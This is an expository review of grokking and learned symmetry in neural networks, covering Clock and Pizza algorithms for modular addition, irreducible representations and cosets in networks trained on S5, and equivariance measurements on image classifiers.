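Nanda and colleagues varied the share of the addition table modulo 113 used for training. With 10% or 20%, the network memorized its training pairs and had still not generalized after 40,000 epochs. With 30% to 50% it grokked, and with 60% or more it generalized without a delay. Modulo 401, networks trained on 5% or 10% of the table never generalized, but those trained on 20% did so without a delay. Ten percent of that table is about 16,000 pairs, which is more than the whole table modulo 113, so the number of examples alone doesn't determine whether a network generalizes.

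The theory of Mohamadi and colleagues predicts that a sufficient share is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of n. Raising n from 113 to 401 should then cut the share by about a third. The thresholds above are consistent with this but too coarse to test it properly.

Networks take much longer to generalize near the threshold. Power and colleagues found this on a table for combining permutations of five objects. When the training data covered around 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. On some other tables, the network did not generalize at all. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorized the training examples, even with 95% of the table.

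### Addition on circles

Nanda and colleagues also worked out how the trained network adds. It first converts each number into an embedding, a list of activations that places the number on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, the number a has the angle 2πka/n and the coordinates cos(2πka/n) and sin(2πka/n). Adding s to a rotates this point by 2πks/n, so each circle carries one of the two-dimensional irreps of the cyclic group.

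The network then combines the two angles by multiplying coordinates. If α and β are the angles of a and b on one circle, then

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and a similar identity gives the sine. Finally, it scores every candidate answer c by adding up cosines over the frequencies it uses:

score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. If a increases by s, the pattern of scores shifts by s places, which is the symmetry of the task.

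If n = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, consecutive numbers are 51.4 degrees apart, which puts 5 at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. The angles add up to 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2.

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
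| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frequencies 1 and 2 | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score 0.62. Frequency 2 gives its highest wrong scores to different answers, so adding it raises the right answer's score to 2 and lowers the highest wrong score to 0.40. Combining frequencies matters more for larger tables. Modulo 113, a network that used only frequency 14 would give a candidate eight places from the right answer a score of 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's. At frequency 35, the same candidate scores −0.990.

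Strong evidence supports this account of the network. The transformer trained on addition modulo 113 used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of cosines at these frequencies accounted for 95% of the variance in its scores over all input pairs and candidate answers. Removing these frequencies from the outputs made the network worse than chance, while removing everything else cut the error by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also trained other networks with weight decay, including two-layer transformers and networks for other prime moduli, and found versions of the same method in every one that generalized.

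He and colleagues explain how individual neurons together carry out this method. In a two-layer network, each neuron learns one frequency, and its output mixes the correct cosine with noise that depends on where its wave starts. The starting points are spread evenly around the circle, so most of the noise cancels when the network adds up the neurons. In an idealized version of the network, some noise remains, so the network computes a slightly flawed sum of cosines, with false peaks at 2a and 2b that are half as high as the true one. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the false peaks are at 3 and 1, but the highest peak is still at the correct answer, 2.

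### Clock and Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that some networks combine the two angles differently. The paper calls the method of multiplying coordinates the Clock, because it adds angles the way a clock hand moves forward by some hours. The other method, the Pizza, takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The lines for different answers cut the disc into slices, like a pizza.

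The weakness of the Pizza is that midpoints can fall close to the centre, where the slices meet. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. Both midpoints are exactly at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. The formula for the scores on one circle shows the same problem:

|cos(πk(a − b)/n)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which shrinks when a and b are nearly opposite. Modulo 7, the first factor is 0.22 at frequency 1 for two numbers that are three places apart, so the right answer's lead over the next-best answer falls from 0.38 to 0.08. At frequency 2, the same numbers are neighbours on the circle, and the factor is 0.90. A network with several circles can therefore use some frequencies to compensate for small leads at others.

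Zhong and colleagues saw this in a transformer trained on addition modulo 59 with its attention held constant. Attention sets how strongly the inputs influence each other, and it makes multiplication easy. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from one circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. When they kept only one circle, the network got 32.8% of the pairs right, and its failures were concentrated at particular values of a − b. With three circles it got 91.4%. A standard transformer with normal attention used the Clock method and scored 100% with three circles. Changing the width of the network or the strength of its attention could switch it abruptly between the methods. Some networks used several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, and others used arrangements that weren't circles at all.

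If a increases by s and b stays the same, the Clock's scores shift by s places and are otherwise unchanged. The Pizza's scores also shift, but they grow or shrink as well because a − b has changed. A Pizza network can therefore answer every pair correctly while its scores have a nonzero equivariance error.

Zhong and colleagues measure the difference between Pizza and Clock networks by comparing how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same a − b to how much it varies over all pairs. This ratio was 0.17 for their Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports ratios between 0.976 and 0.990 for networks trained modulo 31 with several learning rules, so all of them resemble the Clock network by this measure.

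### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. It models this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that fit the first condition are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that fit the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that differ by multiples of a fixed divisor of the modulus n, which is 91 here.

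A prime n has no such divisors, but McCracken and colleagues observe that a wave can still have nearly equal values across a group of numbers, which they call an approximate coset. It consists of the numbers within a few steps of a centre, where each step moves the wave to the next point on its circle. Modulo 7, the step is 1 for frequency 1 and 4 for frequency 2. Around the answer 2, frequency 1 gives the approximate coset {1, 2, 3}, and frequency 2 gives {5, 2, 6}. These are the candidates with positive scores in the table above, and 2 is the only number in both sets.

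The number of frequencies needed grows slowly with the modulus n. McCracken and colleagues prove that about log n random frequencies are likely to give the right answer a clear lead over the wrong ones. For the right answer to have at least an even chance of leading every wrong answer by 0.1 per frequency, their formula requires four frequencies when n = 113 and eight when n = 12,769, which is 113 squared.

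They tested the account on transformers of both the Clock and Pizza types and on ordinary feedforward networks, with one to four layers and with prime and composite moduli. The number of frequencies rose with the logarithm of n. Single waves described almost all first-layer neurons well, and replacing neurons with fitted waves generally did not reduce accuracy. When the modulus was 66, all the architectures tended to use frequencies that divide 66, for which the cosets are exact. This is the most specific evidence for the comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem, because there would be no obvious reason for this tendency if the networks needed only a handful of waves.

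The exception is a network with a single hidden layer and no trained embedding, which learns roughly all of the n/2 frequencies. Adding a layer or a trained embedding reduces the number to a few, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

Their account describes which waves a network uses and how their overlap identifies the answer. It doesn't refute Zhong and colleagues, because it leaves open how the network combines a with b, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly argues that the architectures compute the same map from pairs of angles to a single angle through different intermediate steps. Whether this counts as one algorithm or two depends on how detailed the description is. The differences in intermediate steps still affect which pairs a damaged network gets wrong.

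### Learners that are not neural networks

Grokking requires neither a neural network nor gradient descent. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found delayed generalization in several other models, including linear regression. *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) showed it for modular arithmetic with the kernel-updating algorithm that Tomàs and colleagues later used. In arithmetic modulo 61, the algorithm fitted its training pairs exactly in every round, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for about the first eight rounds and then rose quickly to 100%.

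The kernel had been changing all along. The part that relates a to b gradually became circulant, meaning its rows are shifted copies of one another, as in the addition table. Each entry of a circulant matrix depends only on the relative positions of two numbers, so the matrix builds in the shift symmetry. It also acts on each wave separately. Mallinar and colleagues proved that with suitable circulant features, kernel regression on the complete table does the same wave calculation as the networks.

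To test how much structure a learner needs, they then transformed the inputs with a circulant matrix of random numbers and trained an ordinary kernel method, with no feature learning, on the result. It generalized, and did better than the algorithm that learned its own features. Neural networks trained on 17.5% of the table reached 100% accuracy within several hundred epochs on the transformed inputs, but not within 3,000 epochs on the original ones. Building in the shift symmetry was therefore enough for generalization, and the particular numbers in the matrix didn't matter much.

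Tomàs and colleagues instead gave the algorithm too little symmetry. They started it with features that encoded only the swap of a and b and trained it on a random half of the addition table modulo 29. It got a held-out pair right exactly when the swapped pair was in the training set, so it generalized only within the orbits of the swap symmetry.

These results suggest that the waves come mainly from the task. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. If a network has learned that neither the order nor the grouping of additions matters, its embeddings must lie on a closed curve that winds around several circles at once. This doesn't explain how training produces such embeddings. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that gradient descent won't necessarily find waves just because they can solve the task, and investigates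 whether the cause is how the training data shape the first updates to the weights.

### Different frequencies in every run

Nanda and colleagues trained five transformers on addition modulo 113 that differed only in their random starting weights. One used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, while another used only 40, 44 and 53. No frequency appeared in more than two of the five networks.

He et al. attribute the frequency each neuron learns to its starting weights. Each neuron starts with all frequencies, which grow at different rates. The frequency that starts with a large amplitude and well-matched input and output waves grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron. Theorists have proved a related result for other groups, in which training selects single irreducible representations.

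When n is prime, nothing in the complete table favors one frequency over another. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant keeps correct sums correct, because ma + mb = m(a + b), and it turns each frequency into another. Since the symbols are arbitrary, a network has no information that distinguishes the original numbering from the multiplied one.

A network can therefore recover the group without recovering the usual order of the numbers. At frequency 14 modulo 113, 8 sits next to 0 on the circle, because 14 × 8 is one less than 113. Every frequency still puts the 113 numbers at 113 different points, and rotating the circle still corresponds to adding a constant. Two networks can add every pair correctly and share no frequencies. A researcher who compared their features frequency by frequency would then find no match, even though both networks had learned the same symmetry.

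With a composite modulus, some frequencies do not distinguish all the elements of the group. Modulo 66, frequency 11 places the numbers at only six points on a circle, so 0, 6 and 12 share a point. A network that used only this frequency could determine the answer's remainder after division by 6, but not which of the eleven numbers with that remainder was correct.

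## Experiments on the multiplication tables of other groups

Order doesn't matter in modular addition, where 5 + 4 and 4 + 5 give the same answer, but it does in most groups, and a network trained on such a group has more structure to learn. The usual test case is S5, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects. A permutation sends each of the numbers 1 to 5 to one of the same five numbers, with no two sent to the same number. The product ab means applying a first and then b. If a swaps 1 and 2, and b swaps 2 and 3, then ab sends 1 to 3 (by way of 2), but ba sends 1 to 2.

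The network receives two of the group's 120 permutations, a and b, as arbitrary symbols and has to predict their product ab, so the table has 14,400 cells. Multiplying a on the left by a permutation g changes the answer to gab, and multiplying b on the right by h changes it to abh, so the table has an equivariance for each input. Together these changes can turn any pair into any other, so the whole table is a single orbit.

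Chughtai and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 128 neurons on 40% of this table and tested them on the rest. The networks consistently grokked across 50 random starts. Researchers have since disagreed about what these networks learn.

### Matrices or cosets

S5 has seven irreps, of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. One of them assigns 1 to every permutation, so it is useless for the task. The sign irrep assigns +1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. The standard irrep comes from shuffling five coordinates. Shuffling never changes their sum, which leaves four dimensions and a 4-by-4 matrix for each permutation.

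According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices of a and b, multiplies them, and compares the result with every candidate answer c:

score(c) = trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹

The trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, is largest here when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c = ab. For the standard irrep, the trace is one less than the count of numbers that ab and c send to the same place. It is 4 for the right answer and 2 for a candidate that differs from it by one swap. For a cyclic group, the same formula gives the cosines that networks use in modular addition.

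In the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, the traces of the sign and standard irreps explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Computing answers from these traces alone cut the test error by 70%. Their account was weakest on the middle step, matrix multiplication, because they spelled out how neurons could do it only for the one-dimensional case, where each matrix is a single number.

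In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. Their account starts from subgroups, which are subsets of a group that are themselves groups. For example, the 24 permutations in S5 that leave 1 in place form a subgroup. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same permutation gives a coset. If we apply each of these 24 permutations and then a permutation that sends 1 to 2, we get all 24 permutations that send 1 to 2. The subgroup has five such cosets, one for each number that 1 can be sent to. Multiplying in the other order sorts the permutations by which number they send to 1.

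Suppose a neuron has to detect whether ab sends 1 to 5. That happens when a sends 1 to some number k and b sends the same k to 5. In the example that Stander and colleagues give, the neuron adds one value for a and one for b:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if a sends 1 to k | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Value if b sends k to 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If a sends 1 to 2 and b sends 2 to 5, the sum is zero and the neuron outputs zero. If b sends 4 to 5 instead, the sum is 4, and the neuron's output lowers the score of every answer that sends 1 to 5. The neuron applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, so it also outputs zero for some pairs that don't match. A second neuron with the signs reversed gives a positive output for those pairs. There are 25 tests of the form "does i go to j?", and together they identify the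 product.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the permutations of six objects. For over 99% of the neurons, sorting the inputs into the cosets of some subgroup reduced the variation in the neuron's values, in most cases to almost nothing. Deleting the neurons that didn't fit this pattern left the accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. The researchers found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from the trivial case of the sign irrep.

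They also explained why the traces had matched the scores so closely. The number of cosets that ab and c share equals the number of points that both permutations send to the same place, which for the standard irrep is the trace plus one. The two accounts therefore predict much the same outputs, and we can tell them apart only by examining the network's internal computation.

### Vectors that the irreps permute

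Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that each neuron's weights came from a single irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had reported, and were constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had reported. Neither earlier account explained how the neurons combine.

Any rearrangement of a regular tetrahedron's four corners is a rotation or reflection of three-dimensional space. Similarly, the matrices of the standard irrep of S5 permute five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues found such sets of vectors in the weights. The neurons for an irrep also share one direction, u, and each neuron depends on the heights of two of the vectors, meaning how far they extend along u. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the table above are the heights of the five vectors in one possible case.

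With one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors, 25 in all, the score of a candidate c works out as

score(c) = −sum over p and q of (p · ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)q) × ReLU(u · p − u · q)

where p and q each run over the five vectors. The inputs and the candidate enter only through a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when c = ab. Replacing a by ga therefore moves every score from c to gc and changes nothing else, and the same holds for b on the other side. The function is equivariant in both inputs, although nothing in the architecture requires it.

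Changing a only permutes the five vectors, so the neurons exchange roles and their sum stays the same. This holds only if all 25 pairs are present with equal weight and all the neurons use the same u.

With the heights above, and up to a constant and a scale factor, a candidate c loses one point for each unit of height that a vector gains when a⁻¹cb⁻¹ rearranges the vectors. The right answer leaves every vector in place, so it loses no points. A candidate loses 2 points if it swaps the vectors at heights 4 and 2, and 8 points if it swaps those at 4 and −4. The right answer's lead over each of these candidates is the same for all 14,400 pairs.

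Wu and colleagues tested trained networks for the symmetry by comparing the right answer's score across all pairs with the same product, and found that the networks were approximately equivariant. Their measure leaves out the scores of wrong answers, so it is narrower than the equivariance error.

### From an explanation to a guaranteed accuracy

Wu and colleagues then used their explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy. The obvious way to establish a network's accuracy is to run it on all 14,400 pairs. A correct explanation should provide a shortcut, and their method has four steps:

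1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly, using the vectors and directions found in the real one.
2. Compute the right answer's lead in the idealized network. Because this network is equivariant, one pair is enough.
3. For each pair, calculate an upper limit on how much the differences between the real and idealized weights could reduce that lead.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the limit.

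If the lead is 8 and the differences can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must be right on that pair. A bad explanation produces an idealized network far from the real one, so the limits on the differences are large and the guarantee is weak, but the guaranteed accuracy can never be higher than the true accuracy.

For 45 of 100 networks trained on S5, the method guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. This speedup has no practical use on a table this small, because the exact accuracy is easy to compute. The result is still useful as a test of the explanation, since the method works only if the network is close to the equivariant function.

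The guaranteed accuracy was close to either 100% or zero for most networks and averaged 50.4%, but checking every pair showed an average accuracy of 100%. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45% departed from the explanation. In some, the direction u varied from neuron to neuron. These networks had higher error and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on an inferior solution. In others, some pairs of vectors were missing. A network can thus fill in the whole table correctly without computing the equivariant function that Wu and colleagues describe, much as the Pizza networks add correctly with scores that depend on a − b.

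A similar bound based on cosets alone guaranteed 0% for every network. This is only weak evidence against the coset account, since turning an informal account into a bound involves pessimistic choices. But it does show that the account is incomplete, because it doesn't determine which values the cosets get, whereas the shared heights do. Many assignments of values make matching pairs cancel, and some of them also give sums near zero for pairs that don't match.

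Wu and colleagues also weakened one of the original arguments for cosets. Stander and colleagues had altered their networks in ways they expected, based on their coset explanation, to help or harm performance. Reversing the sign of one input's values reduced accuracy to 0%, reversing both left it at 100%, and replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the error. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to networks trained on addition modulo 53, and the effects went in the same directions. Since 53 is prime, that group has no subgroups apart from itself and the identity, so cosets can't explain the effects there. The original results therefore don't favour cosets over other explanations that predict the same effects.

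### Why each neuron settles on one irrep

These studies describe networks after training. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved how part of the structure forms during training, for every finite group. Their network has two layers, and its neurons square the sum of their inputs instead of applying ReLU as in the earlier networks. From random starting weights, gradient descent in infinitely small steps (gradient flow) drives each neuron, with probability one, to a single irrep, or to an irrep and its complex conjugate if the irrep involves complex numbers.

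The theorem also describes the weights within the irrep. A neuron has three lists of weights, one for each of the two inputs and one for the output. The part of a list that belongs to a d-dimensional irrep is a d-by-d matrix of coefficients, with 16 entries for the standard irrep of S5. Training reduces each matrix to rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single row. It also aligns the three matrices, making the output matrix a positive multiple of the product of the two input matrices. In modular addition, this alignment means the output wave's starting angle is the sum of the two input waves' starting angles.

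The irreps within a neuron compete, as the frequencies do in modular addition. Within each irrep, the product of two of the matrices drives the growth of the third. Because the total size of each list is fixed, one irrep can grow only if others shrink. Training could also stop at a mixture of irreps or a matrix of higher rank, but He and colleagues show that it reaches such a point from a random start with probability zero.

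Wu and colleagues had already observed rank-one, aligned coefficients in ReLU networks, so the pattern is not specific to squaring. The proof, however, assumes a simplified loss that is accurate while the network's scores are small, and assumes that the pattern of the weights is trained before their overall scale. He and colleagues prove perfect accuracy only for commutative groups, with some exceptions. For groups in which order matters, they rely on experiments, including one on a group with 21 elements.

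Most importantly, the network trains on the complete table, which leaves no pairs to predict. The theorem therefore explains which structure forms, but not why a network trained on 40% of the table generalizes to the rest. He and colleagues list that question, along with grokking, as open. The theorem also doesn't establish that a network as a whole is equivariant, which according to Wu and colleagues depends on how the neurons fit together.

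### Different irreps in different networks

The irreps a network learns depend on its random initialization, as the frequencies do in modular addition. In the 50 networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on S5, the sign and standard irreps were the most common, and no network learned the six-dimensional one. Most networks used two irreps, but some used more. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks' solutions belong to one family, but that studying one network doesn't reveal which of these solutions another will use.

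The networks learned the standard irrep more often than the four-dimensional irrep obtained by multiplying it by the sign, even though the latter performs better for weights of a given size. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the size of the smallest set of vectors that each irrep permutes. The standard irrep's smallest set has five vectors, so a complete set of neurons numbers 25. The other irrep's smallest set has ten, so it requires 100 neurons, most of the hidden layer. The size of the smallest set also predicts the order of popularity of the remaining irreps, while their dimension does not.

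He and colleagues found the opposite tendency in very wide networks trained on S4, the permutations of four objects, where more neurons learned irreps of higher dimension. These irreps have more coefficients, so random initialization gives them a larger share of the weights. The two findings may be compatible. In a narrow network with weight decay, an irrep that needs many neurons is at a disadvantage, while in a very wide network the initial share may matter more. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey, lists the distribution of learned irreps as an open problem. A solution would give the probability of each irrep for a given width and strength of weight decay. The survey also mentions a way to read a group's multiplication table from the weights of an invariant network.

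Levine argues that it matters for safety which solution training finds, because networks with equally low training error can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. The same network before and after grokking is a simple example. Another would be a network that had memorized its training pairs and otherwise learned only the sign irrep. It could narrow an unseen product down only to 60 of the 120 permutations.

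The variation between fully trained S5 networks is a less direct example, because two networks that fill in the whole table correctly agree on every valid pair. They could still differ on artificial inputs, such as a blend of two permutations' symbols, and such differences would matter more in tasks whose inputs can't all be listed.

### Why tables and pictures come out differently

Networks can learn the S5 table with 60% of it missing, but the networks that Perin and Deny trained on rotated digits mostly failed when a single pose of a single digit was missing. This is probably because each element of a group appears in many entries of its table. With 40% of the S5 table in the training set, each permutation is the first input in about 48 pairs and the second input in about 48. The network uses the same weights for a permutation every time it appears, so many products constrain those weights.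 A held-out pair combines two permutations that the network has learned to handle.

By contrast, a left-out pose, such as the upright 5, never appears for its class. The network receives pixels rather than separate symbols for "5" and "upright" that it could recombine.

This explanation is an inference from separate experiments, and two facts complicate it. First, each answer occurs only once in each row of a group's table, so if the pair (a, b) is held out, no training example has a as the first input and ab as the answer, just as no training image is both upright and labelled 5. A missing combination therefore does not by itself prevent a network from answering correctly. Second, frequent reuse is not always enough. When Tomàs and colleagues removed the pairs of equal numbers from addition modulo 61, every number still appeared in 120 training pairs, but their kernel algorithm got all the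 missing pairs wrong. Those pairs followed a pattern, as the missing pose does, whereas the pairs held out in the S5 experiments were scattered.

An experiment on S5, the group of permutations of five items, could test whether networks predict missing products because each permutation appears in many training pairs or because the missing pairs are scattered across the table. One set of networks would train without the 576 pairs (a, b), 4% of the table, in which a sends 1 to 2 and b sends 2 to 5. Each permutation would still appear in at least 96 pairs as a and at least 96 as b. A second set would train with 576 random pairs removed. If only the first set failed on its missing pairs, the pattern of the gaps would matter, and the reuse of permutations across pairs could not alone explain the success on tables. If both sets succeeded, reuse would be the better explanation.

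The matching experiment with pictures would use hundreds of classes and leave out one randomly chosen pose for each, so that every pose is missing for some classes and present for many others. If networks still failed on the missing poses, scattering the gaps across classes would not be enough to make them generalize, and the more likely obstacle would be that pixels don't encode the object and its pose separately.

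## Measurements on image classifiers

Researchers cannot test an ordinary image classifier on every possible photograph, so they transform a sample of its inputs and measure how much its outputs or features change. Many of these classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and few have any built-in symmetry beyond the shift symmetry that convolutional networks were designed to have.

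### The Lie derivative

To measure how a network's output changes as a transformation begins, Gruver and colleagues used the Lie derivative. Let gₜ be a rotation by the angle t. The output for the rotated picture, transformed back to the original position, is ρ(gₜ)⁻¹f(gₜx). The Lie derivative is the slope of this quantity at the start:

Lf(x) = d/dt [ρ(gₜ)⁻¹f(gₜx)] at t = 0

The slope is zero for an equivariant network, because the back-transformed output never changes. The local equivariance error is the squared slope divided by the number of outputs, averaged over many images.

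Suppose a classifier with two labels is 90% confident that a picture shows a chair and 10% confident that it shows a table. After the picture is rotated by one degree, the confidences are 89.8% and 10.2%. Each changes by 0.002 per degree, so the local error for this picture is (0.002² + 0.002²)/2, or 0.000004. The same classifier might still call the chair a table after a quarter turn, and the derivative at the upright position would not show that. Gruver and colleagues found similar trends with two other measures that moved images by up to ten pixels, which is still a much smaller change than a quarter turn.

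An advantage of the derivative is that the chain rule splits the whole network's error into a sum of contributions from its layers. Each contribution is the asymmetry a layer introduces, enlarged or reduced by the layers after it.

### 410 trained classifiers

In 2022, Gruver and colleagues applied the measure to 410 published classifiers, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and networks made mostly of fully connected layers. The error depended mainly on accuracy, with more accurate models being more equivariant under shifts, rotations and slanting. Many transformers had smaller errors than many convolutional networks, although convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position, which should have given them an advantage with shifted images. Among models of equal accuracy, there was no significant difference between the designs.

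Blurring the features before shrinking them, a design change meant to reduce equivariance error, lowered the error of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. Larger models, more data and better training methods also produced larger reductions in other networks. One of these training methods relied heavily on blending pairs of training images and pasting pieces of one into another, which has no obvious connection to equivariance.

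More data and better training may improve accuracy and equivariance separately, so the correlation between them does not show that equivariance made the models accurate. The models were less equivariant on new photographs than on their training photographs, and the gap was larger for medical images of tissue and retinas. Convolutional networks and transformers had gaps of similar size.

Gruver and colleagues also fine-tuned a transformer pretrained on other images to classify handwritten digits rotated to random angles. It misclassified 1.14% of the test digits, a lower error rate than four of the six specialized rotation-symmetric networks in their comparison. The best of the six misclassified 0.68%. The training digits covered all angles, so the transformer did not have to generalize to angles it had not seen.

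### Aliasing

Much of the remaining error comes from aliasing, which happens when a grid of pixels is too coarse to record the detail in a scene. For example, a wave that rises and falls seven times across a row of eight pixels has the same values at those pixels as a wave that rises and falls once, so the pixels record a slow wave that isn't in the scene.

The false wave also moves the wrong way. If the scene shifts half a pixel to the right, the false wave shifts three and a half pixels to the left, which puts its peaks where its troughs should be. If the scene shifts one whole pixel to the right, the false wave shifts seven pixels to the left, but because the wave repeats every eight pixels, this looks the same as the correct shift of one pixel to the right. Tests that shift images by whole pixels therefore miss aliasing.

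Networks also create fine detail of their own. The ReLU function cuts off the negative parts of smooth waves, which leaves sharp corners that contain high frequencies. When a network then shrinks its grid of features, fewer points remain to represent this detail. Gruver and colleagues traced much of the error in convolutional networks to these two operations. In vision transformers, the first step, which cuts the image into patches, contributed the most error, and the later nonlinear layers contributed the rest in fairly equal amounts.

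In ResNet-50, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for rotations and changes of scale as for shifts, which suggests a common cause. Aliasing also helps explain why convolutional networks had no advantage. Their filters guarantee equivariance only for shifts by whole pixels, and the networks share most of their other components with transformers.

### Rotated copies of a feature

Some trained networks contain a form of rotation symmetry. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. InceptionV1 has ten neurons that detect curves, each in a different orientation. Rotating an image shifts the activity from one of these neurons to another, much as changing an input permutes the vectors in networks trained on permutations.

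The weights have the same structure. A later curve detector gets positive input from earlier detectors with the same orientation and negative input from those with the opposite orientation, and this pattern rotates with the detector's orientation. An equivariant architecture would force the weights to match this way, but InceptionV1 learned the pattern in training.

The network combines these copies into invariant features. Curve detectors with different orientations feed into a circle detector, and detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads feed into one that responds to both. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and mirror-image pairs become common. This matches the photographs, in which curves run in every direction but dogs are seldom upside down. Olah and colleagues found some copies of this kind in every network they examined that was trained on natural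 images, although some families of copies lacked a member.

Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) point out in *Measuring Learned Equivariance* that measuring an individual layer's local equivariance error requires an assumption about how its hidden features should transform. Gruver and colleagues assumed that the features either stay the same or rotate in place as an image would. Under that assumption, a layer whose features also exchange roles can be exactly equivariant and still appear to have a large error.

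Schlesinger and colleagues propose an alternative that does not require this assumption. It records in a table how similar a layer's features are for every pair of images in a batch. It then rotates all the images by the same angle, makes a second table and compares the two. If rotating the images only rotates, reflects or permutes the features, the tables are identical and the score is 1. A lower score rules out equivariance of this kind, but a score of 1 does not prove it.

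They compared the two measures on networks that process sets of points. The local equivariance error ranked an untrained network first and an exactly equivariant network last, because the untrained network's features were nearly constant and so hardly changed when the input was rotated. The new score ranked the networks correctly. On most of six kinds of task, augmentation raised the final layer's score in networks without built-in rotation symmetry. The exception was adding colour to images, possibly because that task depends more on texture than on position.

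The new score has a weakness too, because it barely detects aliasing. The criticism also matters less for the comparison of 410 classifiers, because a classifier's final output should stay the same under a small rotation, however its hidden features change.

### Correct answers from different evidence

Moskalev and colleagues examined more than accuracy in small digit classifiers and found that the networks used different pixels in different poses to reach the same answer. They trained the networks on 10,000 digits, leaving out the 9s because a rotated 6 looks like one. The networks had to give the same answer despite either quarter turns or sideways shifts by thirds of the image.

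The researchers measured how much a classifier's raw score for each label changes under a transformation, and how much the probabilities computed from those scores change. Their third measure, the similarity of the evidence, compares maps of influential pixels across poses or positions.

| Symmetry | Method | Accuracy | Change in scores | Change in probabilities | Similarity of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
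| Quarter turns | Built in | 94.6% | 0.00 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Quarter turns | Augmentation | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| Quarter turns | Augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.95 |
| Shifts | Built in | 96.6% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Shifts | Augmentation | 96.2% | 50.8 | 0.1 | 0.57 |
| Shifts | Augmentation and penalty | 93.1% | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.95 |

The large changes in scores overstate the problem, because probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 5 and 1 give the same probabilities as scores of 9 and 5, but the measure, half the squared distance between the two sets of scores, counts this harmless change as 16. The low similarity of the evidence is harder to dismiss.

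The penalty in the table adds the change in scores to the training loss, so gradient descent reduces both this change and the classification errors. The penalty raised the similarity of the evidence for quarter turns from 0.17 to 0.95 but lowered accuracy by about six percentage points.

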